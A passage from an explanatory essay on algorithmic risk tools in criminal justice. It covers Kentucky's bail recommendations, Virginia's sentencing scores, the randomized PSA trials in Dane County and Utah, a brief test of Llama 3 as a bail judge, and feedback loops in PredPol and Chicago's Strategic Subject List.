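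House Bill 463, in force from June 8, 2011, changed the phone call in two ways. The judge now had to consider whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, which had previously been optional. The state also began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

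The risk level came from a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, and most other factors added 1 or 2. The 22-year-old in the Public Safety Assessment example had a pending charge, an old misdemeanor conviction and a missed court date. In Kentucky, he would have had 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, a moderate risk. If he had lived in the area for only six months, he would have had 13. If he also had no verified means of support, he would have had 14, the lowest high-risk score, and would have lost the recommendation for release. The judge would have heard only the risk level. His age would have made no difference, because the checklist did not include it.

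About 90% of cases scored below 14, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' practice would have set the cutoff at 3 points. The legislature, which wanted to shrink the jail population, was asking judges to be far more lenient.

### A change that faded

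Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published an evaluation of the law in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said.

The share of people released from jail rose less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at 4 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and calculated that it would have been 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. Many of the people who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have found the money anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new arrests before trial rose along with releases.

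Kentucky's law only encouraged releases, so it was not a test of the New York simulation, which also jailed high-risk people whom judges had released. A court that releases more people and detains nobody new will usually see more missed court dates, however good its scores are.

Stevenson used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the law and treats any departure from it as the law's effect. A sudden change in June 2011 is hard to attribute to anything other than the bill. But the bill was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Jails would then have received fewer people accused of minor offences, who are the easiest to release, so a simple before-and-after comparison could understate the change in judges' behaviour.

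The fade is harder to interpret, because more things change over four and a half years than over a few weeks. For example, Kentucky stopped using the checklist in mid-2013. Judges may have returned to old habits, as Stevenson thinks, but some may have been responding to a different tool.

### What the recommendation added to the score

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same, and left out offences for which police had switched to citations. Release without money bail rose 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants, whose starting rate was 31%, than among high-risk defendants.

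She then compared people on either side of the cut-off, who had nearly the same risk but different recommendations:

1. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 points more likely than those just above to avoid money bail.
2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and fewer people in the moderate group had felony convictions. Subtracting this gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
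3. Some judges may not have heard the risk level at all before the law required it. Albright estimated how many from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases.
4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

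This is stronger evidence than the statewide trend, because any other cause would have to affect people with 13 points but not people with 14, starting in June 2011. The size of the effect is less certain. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so her estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise. Her data also end in 2013, too early to show whether the effect lasted.

The recommendation was based on the same risk levels that most judges had already been hearing, so it told them little new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it changed who would get the blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail if

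P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

where the costs are the criticism she expects, and P(detention) is the chance that the defendant cannot pay. Suppose half of defendants cannot pay, and jailing one costs the judge 2 units of criticism, for an expected cost of 1. A defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 6 units of criticism if she releases him without money bail and he misbehaves. That is an expected cost of 1.2, so she sets money bail. If the legislature's recommendation takes some of the blame and reduces the 6 units to 4, the expected cost falls to 0.8 and she releases him. Her estimate of his risk is still 20%.

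The most obviously low-risk cases fit this explanation. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even for people who faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors. A judge could easily see without a label that their risk was low. Albright also mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over a low bail for someone who went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

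But nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected. The judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. All of these explanations imply that the wording around a score can change decisions even if the score stays the same. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that judges' sentences responded to guideline recommendations that were too high or too low because of arithmetic mistakes.

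Changing a tool's recommendations can also make decisions harsher. After US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their own risk tool, release rates fell by 50%, according to a study by David Hausman that Albright describes. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

The Intercept also reports on a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate-risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Albright examined this pattern in an earlier version of her paper. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it.

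*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) estimates the recommendation's effect at 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Differences in risk scores explain only part of the gap. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

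Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Kentucky elects its judges locally, and the share of defendants who are Black is below 5% in over half of its counties and above 30% in a handful. When Albright compared Black and white defendants before the same judge, the difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

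In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, two judges each hear 1,000 low-risk cases, and both start by releasing 30% of defendants of each race without money bail.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Release rate after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 950 | 50 | 50% |
| Judge B | 600 | 400 | 35% |
| Both judges, white defendants | 1,550 | – | 44% |
| Both judges, Black defendants | – | 450 | 37% |

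Each judge treats Black and white defendants the same, but a gap of more than 7 points opens between the two groups across the two courts combined. Stevenson had similarly found that the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities in release once she allowed for a separate trend in each circuit court.

Training individual judges to treat defendants of both races alike would therefore leave most of the gap in place, though some judges may also have treated them unequally. Albright suggests that judges in more diverse counties followed the recommendation less because they felt it gave them less political cover, but she did not observe their motives. She left the racial analysis out of the main text of the 2025 version, so it deserves less weight than her overall result.

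### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage, when judges sentence people for felonies. According to Bacon's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, the aim was to identify the people least likely to reoffend and give them shorter jail terms, probation or drug treatment. *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's announcement of a lecture by Stevenson, states that there was no net fall in incarceration, despite explicit instructions to lower prison populations.

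Judges used the scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, and that these changes roughly cancelled out. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The final version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

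The evidence that the scores changed sentences is fairly convincing because some people's sentences got longer and others' got shorter. A general move towards harsher or more lenient sentencing after the state adopted the tool would have changed everyone's sentence in the same direction. The finding on reoffending is weaker, because a small benefit could have gone undetected. Suppose judges shifted 100 years of prison time from people who would commit 0.2 offences a year if free to people who would commit 0.3. That would prevent 10 offences, too few to notice in a state's crime records.

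The statewide averages also combine judges who behaved very differently. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool, and the judges they surveyed disagreed about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing at all. This helps explain why a change in policy could have so little overall effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that, across the wider research, risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

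Stevenson and Doleac found racial disparities both in Virginia's risk scores and in how judges applied them. If Black defendants have higher scores on average, judges who followed the tool exactly would still give them longer sentences on average. If judges are also more lenient toward white defendants with the same score, they add a gap that the tool did not create. Albright found this second pattern across Kentucky and cites the Virginia study as evidence of it.

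### Youth as a sign of risk and a reason for leniency

Virginia judges were also systematically lenient towards young defendants, although the tool rated many of them high risk. Stevenson and Doleac do not treat this leniency as a simple mistake. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because they consider young people less to blame.

Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, and their chances of reoffending are 45% and 20%. A judge who cares only about preventing crime would give the 20-year-old the longer sentence, but a judge who cares about blame might give it to the 45-year-old, because she expects better judgment from an older person. If researchers grade the second judge's decisions by who reoffends, they will record an error in prediction, even if she knew both risks exactly.

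Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by giving judges the prediction and seeing whether they change their minds. Virginia's judges had the scores and remained lenient towards the young, which suggests that many were pursuing another aim, though a judge who distrusted the tool would have done the same. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by ignoring this conflict between aims. The criticism applies less to the New York bail research than to studies of sentencing.

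A risk tool is also less useful to judges who refuse to hold youth against defendants, because age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Designers could leave age out, as they did in Kentucky's checklist, but the scores would then tend to understate young defendants' risk and overstate that of older defendants with the same record. Older defendants could spend longer in prison because of a risk they no longer pose.

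The law professor Christopher Slobogin (2021) proposes instead that the law set a range of possible sentences based on what the offender deserves. An expert parole board would then use risk assessment to decide how long the person serves within that range, and in what form. For the burglary, the law might set a range of one to three years for the 45-year-old and six to eighteen months for the 20-year-old. Even if the board thought the 20-year-old very likely to reoffend, it could not hold him longer than eighteen months.

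Age would still count twice in this example, first by lowering the range and then by moving the young man towards the top of it. But the legislature would have openly set limits on both effects. In Virginia, judges decided this individually, and the sentencing data alone cannot show whether a lenient sentence reflected mercy, doubt about the score or a poor guess about whether the person would reoffend.

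## The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County and Utah: randomized trials with real judges

Trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) together with a local table that turns its scores into a recommendation. Judges received the scores in randomly chosen cases, which makes their effect much easier to isolate than in Kentucky and Virginia, where researchers had to infer the effect of risk scores from what changed after each state adopted them. In both trials, judges' decisions moved partway toward the recommendations, but researchers detected no fall in new arrests.

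### How the Dane County trial worked

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Experiments in New York and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, adopted the PSA in April 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities. Around the same time, it shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug testing and began texting people about their court dates. A before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how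 the county and Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab used a randomized trial to isolate the score's effect.

A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. Staff calculated the scores for every case, but the software let them print the report only if the case number was even. Everyone at the hearing could see the case number, so a missing printout was easy to spot. A person arrested twice could have a printed score at one hearing and none at the next.

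In Dane County, officials called commissioners conduct first hearings. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of cases in the trial. He saw 20 to 40 people per session and spent three to seven minutes on each. He mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail. Wisconsin does not allow commercial bail bonds, so a defendant given cash bail must deposit the full amount or stay in jail.

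In every case, Hanson had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and he heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. In even-numbered cases, all three also had the printout, with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court, then at whether the person had another case pending, and then at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he found too crude, or to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a hurried debate about community standards.

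The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. Before the results were in, the county's policy manager wrote in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that staff would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020.

### Decisions changed and outcomes did not

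The final results came four years later. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the printout made decisions harsher for people with high scores and more lenient for people with low ones. For people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, the decisions were:

| Decision | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
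| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The 13-point drop in signature bonds was statistically significant and was matched almost entirely by a rise in small cash bails. In the first year's data, 74% of all defendants got a signature bond in the group with the score, compared with 75% in the group without it. Much as in Virginia, harsher decisions for some people offset more lenient decisions for others.

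Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offence before their cases ended when the commissioner had the score, and 27% when he did not. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Many people could probably pay bail of $500 or less, which may help explain why days in jail did not change significantly.

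A finding of no effect can also mean that a trial was too small. The first year produced 2,262 cases, and at that pace the whole trial would have had about 5,600. At that size, a measured rise of 1 percentage point in new arrests is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3. The trial therefore rules out a large reduction, but not a very small one. The foundation behind the PSA, now called Arnold Ventures, also helped fund this research, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

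In an early analysis, Imai, Jiang and colleagues found signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the data included only 400 women, too few to be confident in the pattern.

Hanson did not expect the overall result. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. When one of the researchers asked him in December 2019 what he would say if it proved to have no effect on missed court dates, arrests or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." Courts often judge a tool by whether its users find it helpful, which would have been misleading in Dane County.

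### Two explanations for the lack of effect

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA poorly separated high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score.

Evidence from elsewhere gives this some support. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* reports a test in Pierce County with an AUC of 0.61 for new arrests, 0.66 for violent arrests and a lower figure for missed court dates. All three are below the 0.67 of the invented tool in the first section.

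But the flat pattern in Dane County could also partly reflect how officials treated high-risk people. From May 2018, the county's pretrial service sent text reminders to everyone it was monitoring. If people with high scores were more likely to be monitored, they would have received more reminders and missed fewer hearings, which would make the score look less accurate than it was.

The second explanation is that cash bail hardly changes what people do. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or be arrested again with a signature bond but not with, for example, a small cash bail. The other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

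If this estimate is right, the trial had almost no chance of finding a benefit. Among people with a score of 5, the printout changed the bond decision for about 13 in 100. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, the printout affected the behaviour of fewer than one person in 100. Even a tool that perfectly identified the people who respond to bail could reduce misconduct by only about 5 percentage points compared with a court that never used bail.

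A more accurate model could help if the problem was a weak score, but if bail itself does little, it would only help the commissioner decide who should get an intervention that has little effect. The second explanation fits the numbers better, though both could be true.

The design of the trial may also have hidden part of the effect. Hanson said he became better at guessing the score in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the score influenced both groups, and the difference between them would understate its effect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, add that a judge who wants to treat all cases alike may largely ignore a tool that is available in only half of them. Judges may also respond less after too many high-risk warnings, or after seeing the tool make mistakes. Raji and Liu recommend accounting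 for this in the design, and experiments in other fields have done so by varying the share of people treated from group to group. In court, that would mean giving some judges scores in most of their cases and others in only a few. Dane County could not have done this because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases.

These objections are reasonable, but there is little reason to think that full adoption would have had a much larger effect. Kentucky gave judges risk levels in every case, and most judges still departed from the recommendation.

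### Judge, judge with score, or algorithm alone

The trial compared a commissioner who had the PSA score with one who did not. The PSA never made decisions by itself, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out how to include that option in the comparison using the first year's data.

They count two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested. Selective labels hide how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomization gets around this when the comparison is between the two groups in the trial. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with these invented results:

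| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 570 | 580 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 180 | 170 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

1. False negatives are visible, and they fall from 180 to 170.
2. Some unknown number of people in each group, T, would have no new arrest if everyone got a signature bond. Because chance formed the groups, T is the same in both, apart from luck.
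3. The false positives are the people in T who got cash bail. There are T − 570 of them without the score and T − 580 with it, so false positives fall by 10.
4. Total errors therefore fall by 20, whatever T is.

The method shows how much the score changed the number of errors the commissioner made, but not the total number. In the real data, the score did not significantly change either kind of error. The commissioner agreed with the recommendation in 75% of cases when he could see it, compared with 70% when he could not.

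The researchers could only calculate a range for how the algorithm alone would have performed. Of the 943 people in the group without scores, the tool would have required cash from 195 who received a signature bond from the commissioner, and their behaviour is on record. It would also have given signature bonds to 89 people from whom he required cash, and nobody knows what they would have done if released that way.

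Suppose that 50 of the 195 were arrested again. The tool would then have made 145 false positive errors that the commissioner avoided. Because of the missing data, we don't know how many false positive errors he made that the tool would have avoided, but there were at most 89, the number if none of the 89 would have been arrested. The tool would therefore have made at least 56 more false positive errors than he did, a difference of about 6% of all cases.

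The real data gave a similar result. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner, especially for non-white defendants, with no clear reduction in false negatives. Which is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better if an unnecessary bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For violent arrests, he was clearly better even if it counts only 0.35 times as much. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

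Angelova's team reached a seemingly opposite result in another city, where most judges did worse than a risk tool when they overrode it. That study held each judge's release rate fixed, so it tested only whether the judge or the tool ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael's team evaluated Dane County's recommendations as written. They called for cash bail in 36% of cases in the group without scores, while the commissioner required it in 25%. Much of the tool's disadvantage may therefore come from the strict table that local officials wrote, and a more lenient table using the same scores might have done better.

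Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at which defendants' scores were worth showing to judges. Using new arrests as the outcome, they found that a court should show the score only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even then, the rate of wrong decisions would fall by only about 1 percentage point.

### A language model in the commissioner's place

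The same method works for any procedure that makes a decision from the recorded facts, so the researchers tried it on Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and gave it the facts used to calculate the PSA. They instructed it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and cash bail if the risks of missed court dates and new crimes were too high. They also required it to answer 0 or 1 and explain its decision.

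Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioner, producing substantially more false positives for every outcome, among men and women and among white and non-white defendants. It was also less accurate overall, and its false negative rate generally did not differ significantly from his.

The test put the model at a disadvantage. It had only a short list of facts, while the commissioner also had the police account and the lawyers' arguments. The prompt also did not mention how often people in Dane County miss court or are arrested again, or that about three quarters of them get signature bonds, so the model had no local standard for what counted as "too high". A different prompt might have made it more lenient without making it any better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so its accuracy is weak evidence of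 theirs. Newer models still face the problem of where to set the threshold, because a defendant's record does not show how much risk a county will tolerate.

### The Utah trial

Utah's judges made a similar decision with much less information. They decided without a hearing or input from lawyers. A judge logged in to an online system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, searched for a criminal record if she wanted to, and chose the conditions of release.

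*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* had announced studies in five counties. The trial randomly assigned each defendant to one group for all of his arrests, so defendants could not move between groups as they could in Dane County. The analysis uses 9,855 cases and includes only each person's first arrest during the trial. It leaves out some people with records from other states because Utah's software could not read those records.

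The table divides all the cases in each group by what the tool recommended and what the judge did. "Release" here means release without cash bail, although some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons. The percentages in brackets are the shares arrested again within two years.

| Recommendation and decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for release, judge released | 13.3% (9.8%) | 18.0% (11.8%) |
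| Tool for release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% (14.0%) | 46.1% (14.8%) |
| Tool against release, judge released | 5.0% (17.4%) | 5.6% (15.9%) |
| Tool against release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% (23.1%) | 30.3% (23.9%) |

The figures of 52.7% and 46.1% are shares of all cases, but the tool recommended release in only about two thirds of them. Among the cases where it recommended release, judges set cash bail 80% of the time without the score and 72% of the time with it.

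Overall, judges released 18% of defendants when they didn't have the score and 24% when they did. With nearly 5,000 people in each group, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the rows gives new arrest rates of 16.3% without the score and 17.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In these counties, the score led judges to require cash less often, with no clear increase in arrests.

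The PSA made Utah's judges more lenient because they had been far harsher than its recommendations, but Dane County's commissioner was more lenient than the recommendations, and the PSA made him stricter at high scores. A court that wants fewer people to face cash bail therefore needs to know how its own judges' decisions compare with the PSA's recommendations before adopting them.

The Utah data also provide some evidence that the PSA can distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Among people released by judges who had not seen the score, 9.8% of those whose PSA results favoured release were arrested again, compared with 17.4% of the others.

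There is little evidence from other trial sites. Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics website, published a document describing a trial in Polk and Linn counties, with two years of randomization and two of follow-up. In January 2024, the Harvard team was still studying whether its two explanations held in other places, and promised to report the combined results later. In a non-randomized study of Mecklenburg County, MDRC, a research organization, found that most changes in release conditions came before the PSA report was ready.

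### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of bail

If only 5% of defendants respond to bail, a judge needs to know who they are. A risk score does not identify them because it estimates only what a person will do if released without bail. To choose between release and bail, the judge also needs an estimate of what the same person will do with bail.

Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types according to what they would do under each decision:

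- "Safe" people would not be arrested again either way.
- "Preventable" cases would be arrested again only if released without bail.
- "Hopeless" cases would be arrested again either way.
- "Backlash" cases would be arrested again only if the judge set bail, for example because a few weeks in jail cost them their job.

A risk score adds the preventable and hopeless cases together, although bail helps only with the preventable ones. A triage score would estimate a defendant's chance of belonging to each of the four types.

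The same types apply to missed court dates. Suppose defendant A has no fixed address and keeps losing track of his hearings, and defendant B has a steady job but would skip a hearing on a minor charge unless he had money at stake. A's sister would pay his bail and B could pay his own, so neither would stay in jail. Among 100 people like each of them, the types might be:

| Type | People like A | People like B |
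|---|---|---|
| Safe | 38 | 68 |
| Preventable | 5 | 20 |
| Hopeless | 55 | 10 |
| Backlash | 2 | 2 |
| Miss court without bail | 60 | 30 |
| Miss court with bail | 57 | 12 |

A's risk is twice B's, so a court that sets bail for anyone above 50% would set it for A and release B. But bail prevents 3 missed court dates per 100 people like A and 18 per 100 people like B. If the court considers setting bail one tenth as bad as a missed date, it should set bail only where that prevents at least 10 missed dates per 100 people, which means setting it for B and not for A. A phone call on the morning of the hearing might help A more than bail would.

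Nobody can observe a person's type, because the judge makes only one decision about that person and sees only its result. The fall from 60 to 57 among people like A could mean 5 preventable cases and 2 backlash cases, or 3 preventable cases and no backlash cases. Imai and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the value officials place on a decision be the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under the other decision. The average value then depends only on totals such as 60 and 57, which researchers can estimate.

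The second part of the sum lets officials account for regret. If a judge sets bail for a safe person, who would have come to court anyway, and for a preventable one, who would otherwise have missed it, both appear and the outcomes look the same. But the safe person did not need to pay, so a court can treat setting bail for them as the worse decision.

Estimating the totals requires comparing people who got bail with similar people who did not. In New York, judges had seen and heard things that the database left out. Utah's judges worked from files. The researchers obtained those files and used Llama 3 to convert the officers' written accounts into numbers. Having the files makes the comparison more believable than most, but it still assumes that two people with the same file would have behaved alike on average, whatever the judge decided.

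### What changed in the Utah analysis

Imai and colleagues recalculated which decisions were best under many different sets of values, and compared the results with those from the ordinary risk-score approach. They did not build a triage score for Utah.

In their framework, the ordinary approach counts a new arrest against the decision if the judge released the person without bail, but not if the judge set bail. It therefore treats bail as if it always worked. In the invented example, the 57 people like A who miss court despite bail would not count against the decision.

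Counting such failures could change the best policy substantially. With missed court dates as the outcome and a small weight on regret, the best policy used much less cash bail than the best policy under the risk-score approach, even though both approaches treated bail itself as equally undesirable.

The case for showing judges the PSA became stronger as the researchers penalized cash bail more heavily, which makes sense because the score had made Utah's judges more lenient. Adding a little regret to the formula also strengthened the case, because it penalized unnecessary bail. Larger amounts strengthened it less, because they also raised the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For some combinations of values, the researchers could not tell from the data whether judges did better with the score or without it.

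The researchers chose these values to illustrate the method and leave the real choice to officials. A county that wanted a triage score would have to decide how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed court date or a new crime. It would also need evidence of how bail affects different kinds of defendants, which records of who was arrested after release cannot provide on their own.

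## PredPol and Chicago's Strategic Subject List: predictions that shape their own data

Bail records have gaps because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Police forecasts have a further problem because they affect where officers patrol. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the department uses those records to make the next forecast. This can produce a feedback loop in which the records confirm the forecast that guided the patrols.

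Two American systems, PredPol and Chicago's Strategic Subject List, are the best-documented cases of predictions that shape their own data. PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, forecast where crimes would occur. The Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. Both have shut down, but governments and police forces are now building new systems of both kinds.

### Forecasting places and ranking people

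PredPol used three facts about each past crime: its type, place and time. The developers adapted their formula from models of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. The expected crime rate in an area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's usual rate, each tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the effect fades. Suppose an area usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and doubles the forecast to 0.04. A week later the same burglary adds only 0.01.

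The software marked the places with the highest forecasts as boxes on a map, each about 500 feet square, for officers to visit during a particular shift. The formula includes no data about the people who live there, but it cannot distinguish a street with more crime from a street where police record more of it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites the news outlet's earlier finding that, in predictions for 38 US jurisdictions, the boxes fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents.

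Chicago's police began ranking people in 2012, with federal grants that eventually reached $3.8 million. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes six versions, all built by a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. They estimated a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. The fifth version used:

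- the person's age at the latest arrest;
- the number of times someone had shot them, or had been recorded as assaulting them;
- their arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs;
- any gang affiliation on file;
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling.

The list initially had roughly 400 people on it. One was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record. In late 2013, a police commander came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes. Later versions scored everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. Someone arrested once for a non-violent misdemeanor could have a score, but a gunshot victim whom police had never arrested could not, because the department had no identification number for victims.

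Police used the scores to choose people for visits like McDaniel's, which were also supposed to connect them with social services. District commanders could also treat a high score as one reason to select someone for a programme of tougher prosecution. A high score could therefore lead to help or to prison, though it did not show whether the person was more likely to shoot someone or to be shot.

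### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. In their model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
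2. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.
3. The district she did not visit gains no balls, whatever happened there.

Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either one. The urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to A and find 60 crimes, while 400 go to B and find 40. The records now stand at 120 and 80, so A still gets 60% of the patrols. More patrols allocated this way will never correct the imbalance, because A gets one and a half times as many patrols as B and therefore produces one and a half times as many records.

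Early luck can also permanently affect where patrols go. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%. If it starts with 60 balls of A's colour and 40 of the other, A's share will usually stay within about 5 points of 60%. An officer who instead chose the district by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two districts were alike.

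When the true rates differ, the gap grows. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the urn will eventually send every patrol to B, whose fair share is 52%. B gains slightly more records per visit, so it gets more visits, which produce still more records. Starting from ten records each, and ignoring luck, the numbers develop as follows:

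| Patrols so far | Records in A | Records in B | Share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 126 | 56% |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 1,585 | 61% |
| 280,000 | 10,000 | 19,953 | 67% |

A department with 20 patrols a day would take over three years to reach the third row and 38 years to reach the fourth. The proof is correct about where the process ends, but the process takes a very long time to get there when the difference in crime is small. It is much faster when the difference is large. If the rates were 10% and 20%, B would have 85% of the patrols after the first 2,000, compared with a fair share of 67%.

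### Discounting the records of heavily patrolled places

Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. This discards a larger share of the records from districts that police visit more often.

In the example with equal crime, 600 patrols in A find 60 crimes and the officer keeps 40% of them, or 24. The 400 patrols in B find 40 crimes and she keeps 60% of them, also 24. The records move from 60 and 40 to 84 and 64, so A's share falls from 60% to 57% and continues towards 50%. If patrols in B found crime 11% of the time, they would find 44 crimes and she would keep about 26. The new records would then match the true ratio of 10 to 11. To avoid discarding data, a department could keep every record and give less weight to those from places it patrols heavily.

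The team tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded drug crime had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, so the urn started by sending 99% of patrols to the first area. Based on estimated drug use, that area should have received 61%. Its share rose to 100% without the correction and moved towards 61% with it. When the researchers replaced the urn with PredPol's formula, the uncorrected forecasts swung widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right level, while the corrected forecasts varied around that level.

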